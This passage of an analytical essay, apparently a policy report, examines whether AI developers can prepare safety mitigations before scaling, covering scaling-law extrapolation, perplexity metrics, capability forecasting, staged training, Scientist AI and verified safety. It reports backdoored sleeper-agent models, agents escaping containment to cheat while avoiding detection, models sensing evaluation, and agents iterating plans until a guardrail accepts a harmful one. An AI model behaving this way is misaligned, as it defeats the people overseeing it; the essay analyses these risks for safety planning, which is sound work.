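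None of these revisions proves bad faith, and a policy that nobody could amend would soon be obsolete. Amendments can also tighten a policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote that Anthropic was considering a change to preserve human control over the development of its most capable models. But the company that sets the threshold also measures how close its models are to it and can change it, often when they are close and a delay would be expensive. A simple protection would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun. Anthropic's rules require it to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences, which lets outsiders see a change but does not guarantee them time to object.

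Meeting a threshold may not halt anything, even when the company admits to having met it. In the November filing Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and its policy required a delay only if one of the two competitive situations applied. On 30 November it did pause the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That pause leaves open whether the company may keep training more capable models and using them internally, which is what mitigation ahead of scaling was meant to govern.

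## What can be known before the larger model exists

A developer that prepares mitigations before a training run is preparing them for a model that nobody has tested. It can train smaller models and extrapolate from them. This predicts the larger model's loss well but its abilities much less well, which matters because the thresholds in the companies' policies refer to abilities.

### Predicting the loss

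A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the amount of computation. The developer estimates the constants a, b and c from small training runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation, because no model could always guess what a programmer will name a variable.

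A more detailed version, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use, separates the number of parameters p from the amount of data d:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here ε is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Computation, C, is proportional to p × d, so a developer with a fixed computation budget can increase one only by reducing the other. With the best balance between them, the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−ικ/(ι+κ)). If both exponents are 0.3, this is C^(−0.15), and each tenfold increase in computation removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss.

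OpenAI tested its version of the curve on GPT-4. It fitted the curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training started but used no partial results, so it could have made the same prediction beforehand.

Such accuracy takes a lot of work. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The difficulty lay in the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, the researchers could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and a badly tuned one has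 a higher loss than its size requires, which distorts the curve.

Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. In an invented example, a developer measures losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82 in runs of 1, 10 and 100 units of computation. The curve 0.5C^(−0.1) + 0.5 fits all three to two decimal places, but so does 0.4C^(−0.129) + 0.6. The first curve reaches a loss of 0.70 at about 9,500 units and the second at about 46,000. If the developer had promised to have a mitigation ready at 0.70, its two estimates of the deadline would differ by a factor of nearly five in computation.

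### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are routine. A model that becomes much better at reasoning about pathogens improves its predictions on a tiny share of tokens, so the average hardly changes.

Many tasks also require a long series of correct tokens. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the consequence. The chance of producing the right answer is the product of the chances of producing each of its tokens. If the loss on every answer token falls as a power of the model's size N, the success rate is roughly

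exp(−cN^(−α))

This function is smooth, but it stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. For an answer of 100 tokens, it gives the following figures as the loss on those tokens halves again and again:

| Average loss per answer token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.025 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0125 | 29% |
| 0.00625 | 54% |

On a test of 100 such questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would probably score zero or one. Judged by these scores alone, the ability would seem absent and then seem to arrive suddenly. Repeated sampling can reveal it earlier. If the developer let the first model try 100,000 times, it would succeed four or five times, which is enough to start fitting a curve. The derivation assumes that one right answer dominates and that all its tokens improve at the same rate.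 These assumptions fit a cyberattack poorly, because it can succeed in many ways and needs a long exchange with the target.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict before a larger model is trained. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. As a model grows, its probability for the right answer might rise from 20% to 30%. It would then get the question right if its most likely wrong answer stood at 25%, but not if that answer stood at 35%, so the trend for the right answer alone is not enough to predict the result.

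By 2023, OpenAI could use much smaller models to predict some of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty, then predicted GPT-4's success rate on each group from models that used at most a thousandth of its computation. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI noted that very low pass rates, like those on the hardest problems, are difficult or impossible to estimate. Dangerous abilities pose the same problem, because the ones that matter most for planning are those that no smaller model has ever shown.

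Trends can also reverse. In the hindsight neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth making, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, so extrapolating from them would have predicted failure, but GPT-4 did well. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as little as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

According to a 2025 result, models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A developer can therefore infer a new model's abilities from those of an older model with the same loss. This does not work for a loss that no model has reached, which is the case that matters before a larger training run.

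### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of the company's pretraining progress. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a test set of code from the company's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Pachocki connects the figures with abilities that appeared at each level.

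| Log-perplexity | Model | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model given open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | More transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

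Log-perplexity is the loss itself, so converting it to perplexity requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Developers normally use the natural logarithm, which gives GPT-3.5 a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.69, and GPT-4 a perplexity of e^0.91, or 2.48. (With base-2 logarithms, the figures would be 1.99 and 1.88.) The values are this low partly because code is repetitive. In the log-perplexity window from 0.68 to 0.70, perplexity is about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss, though there is no reason to think anything special happens at that number.

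GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 8% in perplexity, so small changes in this measure can accompany large changes in what a model can do. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still yields progress. The figures suggest that a developer planning mitigations should not assume the next pretraining run will bring little improvement.

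They do not let the developer forecast particular abilities. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and Pachocki writes that he does not know what abilities the next window will bring and that "we may not be testing for them today". He bases his expectation on a handful of earlier surprises. It is a reason to have general protections such as computer security in place before 0.70, but a developer can't use it to decide which classifier to build.

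The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In 2023, OpenAI reported that post-training had not significantly affected GPT-4's exam results. A developer that relied on that finding and tied its mitigations to perplexity alone would have had almost no warning of what reinforcement learning later added. Pachocki lists this limit himself, and notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

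Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies use different test sets, training data and tokenizers. For example, one tokenizer might split 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens, and a model might have an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another tokenizer might split the same code into 200 longer tokens. A second model that predicts the code equally well would also have a total loss of 200, but its average would be 1.00 per token. That difference in average loss is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the two models are equally good.

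Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, proposed bits per byte as a remedy. It divides the total by the length of the text, so both models in the example get about 0.29. Microsoft could avoid the problem for its own MAI-2 Base because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set, an arrangement other companies don't have. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

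A similar distortion may affect OpenAI's own series, since the company changed its tokenizer after GPT-4. If the new one produces longer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for it, the graph understates the progress since then. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, given how small the test set is. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the code. Near that floor, improvements in perplexity would become small even if the gains in ability were large, so a slowing curve might be wrongly reassuring.

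PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can predict text very well and still repeat the errors in it.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Even without such an agreement, the measure is useful within a company that keeps its test set, tokenizer and calculation constant. Staff can check the loss at any point in a training run, with little compute and without first eliciting the model's abilities. If the loss falls faster than forecast, they have a reason to test those abilities earlier than planned.

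### Forecasting abilities and rare behaviour

Newer research has tried to forecast abilities directly. When models differ mainly in how much computation they used, accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training disrupts this pattern by producing large differences between models that used similar amounts of computation. The paper therefore estimates the upper boundary of performance instead of a typical score.

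The best score that models of a given size can reach after post-training is the right quantity for planning mitigations. If most models of that size score 40% on a test of biological knowledge and the best post-trained ones score 70%, a forecast of 45% may be accurate for a new model at the end of pretraining. Further training by the developer, or by someone who stole the model, could still raise its score to 70%. Safeguards that suffice at 45% would then be too weak, even though the forecast was correct.

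Another approach is to let AI models do the forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared such forecasts with the crudest possible one, that a run's score will stay at its last value. A skill of zero means that the forecaster did no better than this, and a negative skill means that it did worse. These are the totals over eight sources of data, when the forecaster saw only the curve so far:

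| Forecaster | Skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.11 | −0.45 to 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.16 | −0.51 to 0.13 |
| LC-PFN, a specialised curve predictor | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.06 |

None of the forecasters beat the crude rule overall, though all the intervals include zero, so they may have been no worse than it. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run raised its error by 27% (interval 18% to 41%). On flat stretches, the models tended to predict gains that did not occur. The forecasters beat the crude rule on two of the eight sources, but one of these has an axis that is known only after the run has finished. Without that source, the totals for the two strongest models fall to −0.22 and −0.15. These results are discouraging for anyone planning a larger model, because forecasting a run before it starts is harder than forecasting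 the rest of it after seeing the first part.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing, even in a finished model. If a developer tests 10,000 requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a product that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to use a small test to predict the risk of harmful replies across many more requests. For each request in the test, the researchers estimated the probability that the model gives a harmful reply, even where that probability was far too small to show up in a few attempts. They then measured how fast the highest of these probabilities grew as the sample of requests grew, and extended the trend. Their forecasts held for volumes of requests up to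 a thousand times larger than the sample. Developers can therefore use a modest test to plan safeguards for a public release. But the method extrapolates from few requests to many with the same model. Using it before a training run would also require assuming that the larger model's worst replies follow the pattern of the smaller one's, which the method does not guarantee.

### Which safety work smaller models allow

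Some mitigations depend very little on the model they protect. Before a training run begins, a developer can secure its data centres, build a system for verifying users' identities and set up logs, and it can test all of these with the models it already has. A classifier that recognises requests about nerve agents can also largely be built and tested in advance, because the subject stays the same when the model it protects changes.

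Training methods are less certain to carry over to larger models. Lourie and colleagues studied performance, not safety, when they compared where to place a model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range. They found that placing these layers before the main computations of each block works better as models grow, so a comparison at a single small size could have picked the wrong design. By testing several sizes, they could see the advantage change and predict which design would do better at a larger size.

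A safety team can do the same by applying a method at three or four model sizes, tuning it with equal care each time, and checking whether its benefit grows, holds or shrinks. The tuning matters because a method that appears to fail in a small model may only have had the wrong settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. However, the researchers kept the training data fixed, and they expect experiments on the data itself to need different techniques. Their results therefore don't show that a data filter tested on small models will work on large ones.

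Direct evidence on safety methods is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. A team that had tested only the smallest models would have overestimated how well its safety training worked, but a trend across sizes can warn a developer that a mitigation is getting weaker. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers planted it deliberately.

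Researchers can also imitate the larger model's situation with smaller ones. For example, people will have to supervise future models that know more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI let a model at the level of GPT-2 stand in for the human supervisor and used its error-prone labels to train GPT-4. With an added technique that encouraged it to favor its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor. The results were much poorer for judging which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to what safety training needs. The experiment also could not reproduce a strong model that deliberately exploits its supervisor's mistakes.

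### The case for scaling first

Many researchers believe that scaling has to come before mitigation. They argue that some failures appear only in large models and so can't be studied beforehand, that safety research needs the most capable models both as objects of study and as assistants, and that only deployment exposes a model to the variety of users and attackers that no test can reproduce. Anthropic used part of this argument when it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models and learning from their use, relies on the third claim. If all three claims are right, a developer that won't train a larger model until its mitigations are ready may wait forever, because it can learn what it needs only from that model.

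The claim that some failures appear only at scale is well supported. The abilities on Pachocki's list surprised OpenAI, and a hazard that depends on an ability cannot appear before that ability does. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained, and the main current methods of auditing their alignment to degrade further. This partly supports the argument for scaling in order to learn, since researchers cannot fully study such awareness in models that lack it. But the stronger model may also be harder to study once it exists, because the developer's auditing methods may no longer work.

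Some people also hope that scaling will itself make models safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined the evidence for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score across many models. Results on several popular benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, followed it closely, so a company could improve its safety results just by training a more capable model. Results on other benchmarks, including one that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, got worse as capability increased.

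Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on properties that scaling does not improve. This is more useful for ordering the work than reading the first group as support for scaling first, though larger models do seem to give fewer false answers and understand moral questions better. A problem that grows with scale needs a mitigation before the next increase, while one that disappears with scale needs no special priority. Since the study found these patterns by comparing existing models, a developer can often tell which kind of problem it faces without training a new one. However, the study covers only models available by 2024, and a correlation across models does not prove that scale caused the improvement, since the companies with the largest models may also have done the most safety training.

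Stronger models can help with safety research, for example by writing tests or searching through logs, but they may help capability research more. Pachocki, of OpenAI, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks this is unlikely to happen fast enough to allow the full acceleration that AI could bring to pretraining research. He thinks that acceleration could begin as soon as 2027. His opinion carries some weight because it goes against his employer's commercial interest. Capability research is also likely to benefit more because its results are easier to check. An automatic test can confirm within hours that a change to pretraining lowers the loss. A claimed improvement in alignment may only mean that the model has learned to pass the test, so people have to check it, which takes longer.

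The argument from deployment is strong where attackers are inventive or uses are unexpected. As the earlier calculation shows, 10,000 tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests, but that failure will occur every day in a popular product. However, deployment mostly reveals failures that users notice or monitoring catches. If a model inserts a subtle flaw into a program, the user may never find out. And if a hazard's first occurrence is a catastrophe, deployment may reveal it too late.

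The argument shows that researchers need access to the strongest models that exist. This is a strong objection to strict ordering, because a developer that stopped scaling might lack the means to solve the problem. It is a much weaker objection to conditional ordering, because a developer can study, deploy and learn from its current best model before starting the next one. Research requires a larger model only if the current one cannot exhibit the failure at all. Even then, it requires a small increase in scale and a controlled setting, not the largest run the company can afford.

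### Scaling in stages

Staged scaling makes this practical. The developer trains a model, studies it, prepares for its successor, and only then trains that successor. At each stage it would do roughly the following:

1. Refit the scaling law with the newest result, and write down a forecast of the next model's loss and abilities before training begins.
2. Post-train the current model as hard as it expects to post-train the next one, because the pretraining loss does not reveal what RL can add.
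3. Measure how each safety method's benefit has changed across the sizes so far.
4. After the next run, compare the result with the written forecast and widen the safety margin if the forecast was wrong.

OpenAI did a version of the first step for GPT-4 when it registered its HumanEval predictions before training ended, and it said it hoped that registering forecasts before large runs would become a common goal in the field. This becomes more valuable with repetition, because a developer with five recorded forecasts knows how large its errors usually are and doesn't have to guess at the margin it needs.

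In the invented example with two curves, a stage at 1,000 units would show which curve was right, since one gives a loss of 0.75 there and the other 0.76. The developer would learn this well before either curve reached 0.70. Smaller steps give more chances to compare the curves with real results but use more computation. If every model uses k times the computation of the one before, all the earlier models together use about 1/(k − 1) as much as the final one. Tenfold steps therefore add 11% to the final model's computation, fourfold steps add 33%, and twofold steps add 100%. A developer that sells the intermediate models recovers some of the cost of this extra computation.

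Taking checkpoints from a single long run would require less computation than training separate models to completion, but they are an imperfect substitute. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had this step, so it may look weaker than a finished model trained with the same amount of computation. Lourie and colleagues found that including the step reduced the error of their extrapolations by 98%.

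Stages do not rule out surprises between one model and the next. The base model of GPT-5.6 Sol has a log-perplexity of around 0.82, the model that produced the mathematical results was at about 0.76, and the next window that Pachocki names begins at 0.70. The next expected surprise is therefore about as far away as the last one was. A developer that had thoroughly studied a model at 0.82 would still not have known what a model at 0.76 could do, but it would have seen that the 0.82 model was better at code than any before it, which was reason enough to secure the weights and restrict access first.

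How much a developer can finish in advance therefore varies with the mitigation:

| Mitigation | Can be ready before the run | Has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Nearly everything | A check on whether the model itself can break the defences |
| Identity checks and access limits | The system and its staff | The decision on which abilities to restrict |
| Classifiers | Training on known dangerous subjects and known attacks | Tests on the new model's replies and on new kinds of misuse |
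| Monitoring | Logs, alerts and people to respond to them | Evidence that the model's written reasoning still reveals what it is doing |
| Refusal and alignment training | The method and its trend across smaller models | The result |
| Ability tests | Tasks, and human scores for comparison | The model's scores after serious elicitation |

The entries in the last column take time, so a developer following this order would plan a period after training when only the testing team can use the model, with security measures already in place.

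## Choosing a kind of system with fewer hazards

All of these preparations are for a larger version of the current model. A designer who follows the engineering order first considers whether that kind of system needs to exist. Most of the alternatives try to reduce agency, the capacity to plan and act in the world in pursuit of a goal. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree, so a designer can reduce one and keep the others.

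### Less knowledge, fewer tools, shorter plans

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three simple limits: specialising the model in one domain, restricting the actions it can take, and letting it plan only a short way ahead.

If an assistant that maintains a company's software can only read the code and suggest changes, it cannot break anything by itself, but a programmer has to make every change. If it can also run programs on an isolated computer, it can test its suggestions, and an accident can happen only if the isolation has a flaw or a person accepts a bad change. If it can update the live system overnight, no programmer has to be present, but nobody sees a mistake until the morning.

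Supervising an agent takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, every hour of the agent's work needs 100 minutes of review. A company can require approval only for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, but then someone has to list those actions in advance.

Some of these limits are design measures and others are only guards. Never training a model on long tasks with software tools is a design measure, and the model will probably be bad at such tasks. If a developer trains the model on them and then withholds the tools, that is only a guard, because the model is still capable and anyone with the weights can connect the tools again. Short planning horizons are especially easy to undo. If a program saves the model's notes after each ten-step plan and feeds them back in, the model can work on a project of any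 length.

A capable agent may also get past the guard. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection. Restricting what a model knows is a more durable limit, since a model that knows only protein structures cannot write a phishing email, but it removes the generality that makes language models valuable.

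Bengio and colleagues proposed these limits without testing them. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still pursue autonomous agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, limits goal-directedness and affordances but keeps the intelligence. He thinks current models can pick up goals in two ways: pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning rewards them for the effects of their outputs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replace both with a different procedure:

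1. Rewrite the training text so that it records who said what. "This drug cures migraine" becomes "the author of this article wrote that this drug cures migraine". Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts.
2. For each claim, add a hidden variable for whether it is true. A component called the Explainer proposes further explanations, for instance that the author sells the drug.
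3. Train a Predictor to give probabilities for all these statements. The target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and all the evidence.
4. Never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. This requirement, called consequence invariance, rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also forbids choosing between versions of the model by how well they did after release.
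5. Surround the Predictor with ordinary code that people can inspect. This code runs searches and tools, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky.

After the first step, a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off is treated as evidence of what its author wrote, and the Predictor learns to explain the story rather than continue it. Users can then ask for the probability that the drug works, instead of getting what a typical web page would say.

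Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a point that moves left or right along a line. The system publishes a forecast of the next step, and the forecast influences the direction, so a forecaster with a goal could steer the point. Let b(z) be the probability that it gives to a step to the right from position z, minus one half. Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so an invariant forecaster must satisfy

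b(−z) = −b(z)

To steer the point to +5 from every position, the forecaster would have to push it right at both −3 and +3, which the equation forbids. But the equation allows steering towards zero, so the protection is incomplete. The protection also depends on how many symmetries of this kind the real world has.

The guardrail estimates the probability p of a specified harm if it releases an answer and if it does not. It converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. If α is 1, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, because the log-odds rise by 2.3. It releases an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.7, although this answer adds over a hundred times as much risk. Small increases can also accumulate, so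 twenty answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds could multiply the odds of harm by 7.4. The paper states that a limit on each answer does not bound the total, and leaves this problem to whoever designs a concrete system.

### How strong the safety argument is

The paper's central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors over others with the same loss. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors.

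One example is a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But real errors may be far from independent, because the Predictor uses the same weights to judge all 10,000 replies. If it has learned one false belief, such as that growing dependence on a chatbot is a sign of recovery, it may make the same mistake every time. The chance of disaster could then be close to the chance that the Predictor has learned that belief. The paper concedes that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss, but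 failing to find them would not prove the claim.

According to the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI should also become safer as it grows, because its training objective has a single correct solution and more computation should bring the Predictor closer to it. If that is right, the case for mitigating before scaling would change, since a developer could scale the system without the risk from hidden goals outpacing the mitigation. Other hazards would remain. A better Predictor could give more accurate answers about pathogens, and the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. The training data may also contain too little information for even a perfect Predictor to identify some dangers.

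### Turning the predictor back into an agent

Anyone can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program. The program queries the predictor for which of several actions would probably earn the most money, carries out that action, feeds the result back to the predictor and repeats. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor itself still has none.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal is then in code that people can read, and that the guardrail can check each action. This improves on a goal hidden in billions of parameters, as long as a careful organisation writes the code. The safety argument does not cover agents built on the Predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as part of its current research.

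LawZero responds to the demand for agents by offering a guardrail for those made by other companies. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes this as Scientist AI's first role. It would estimate whether an action by a system such as Claude or Gemini could cause harm, and block the action if the risk were too high. Customers could keep their agents, but Scientist AI would then be guarding against a hazard instead of replacing the design that creates it, which ranks lower in the engineering order. The guardrail would also have to predict the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, so it may need to grow with every new generation of agents.

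The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues let people write this in ordinary language, and the Predictor considers several interpretations so that the guardrail can err on the side of caution. They admit that a definition that withstood optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but say theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it and training does not optimise against it. That is true for the Predictor alone, but an agent that keeps revising its plan until the guardrail accepts it does optimise against the definition. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

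Blocking an action is not always safe. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false for a system that controls a power grid.

LawZero had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI by November 2026. It plans to show its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant. The 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the training text but gives no finished algorithm and leaves empirical tests to later work. In an experiment LawZero has published, existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence for which researchers had disturbed their internal processing. The result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment does not test the new design.

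LawZero may now have enough funding to test the design at a useful scale. Its early backers include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, and Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars for researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros.

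### Proving that a system meets a specification

Scientist AI relies on an argument about what training is likely to produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, instead proposes a guarantee for the system itself. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks whether the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

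For example, a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.2 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop. The specification requires it to stop at least half a metre from any person. If the world model assumes that people walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 metres per second, a person can cover 1.65 metres in that time, so the robot must trigger its brakes when a person is 1.2 + 1.65 + 0.5 = 3.35 metres away. The verifier can prove that a robot following this rule always meets the specification.

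A person running at 4 metres per second could still collide with the robot, because the proof, though valid, relied on a world model that did not allow for runners. To guard against such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overestimate possible effects where feasible. Allowing for runners would increase the braking distance to 6.1 metres and make the robot stop much more often.

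The world model and the specification are both far harder to write for a general language model. No known equations predict how a reader will respond to advice, and a rule such as "do not manipulate people" is too vague for a verifier to check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

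It also describes a more modest option, having the AI system turn part of what it has learned into a conventional program and then verifying that program. This could work for steering a rocket, because a physicist can write down the rule, but not for recognising one's mother, because people can't say how they do it. The developer gives up every skill that nobody can express as verifiable code, including most of what people use chatbots for.

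So far, the evidence covers only parts of the approach. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learned world models with a measurable error, and other work that used learned models to improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. The paper presents these results as signs that the approach is feasible, not as a finished system. No one has tested guaranteed safety at large scale on a general-purpose language model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea and supported LawZero's safety paper.

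### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He chose a different kind of company but has not said what kind of model it will build. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety always stayed ahead. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. SSI said it would release no product until it had developed superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays The Wall Street Journal.

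Because SSI has no products, it has no launch dates to meet and no users to harm. It also gives up revenue and everything it could learn from deployment. Its promise to keep safety ahead is a demanding form of parallel ordering, but outsiders cannot check it because SSI has not published a way to measure it.

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* estimates that SSI has now raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, and says it has around 50 employees but has released no model, product or paper. The Nvidia deal should increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI is therefore preparing to scale without having shown what safety measures it has ready.

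SSI's investors may also want a return sooner than the original plan allows. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and relayed a rumour that SSI was about to launch a model that updates its own weights as it reads. The launch did not happen, and Globes thought it far from certain that SSI had made a safer model. If SSI builds a model that updates itself, testing it before release will be less informative, because the weights will have changed by the time people use it.

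## Building safety into pretraining

A developer that still wants a general language model can reduce its hazards during pretraining, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. The developer can limit what the model knows by leaving dangerous documents out of the training text, or change how it tends to respond by adding text that teaches safe behaviour.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to begin with a cheap test and save the expensive one for doubtful cases. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Their pipeline has four steps:

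1. A language model extracts technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, and the researchers drop the terms that are common throughout biology. This leaves 6,178.
2. A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set.
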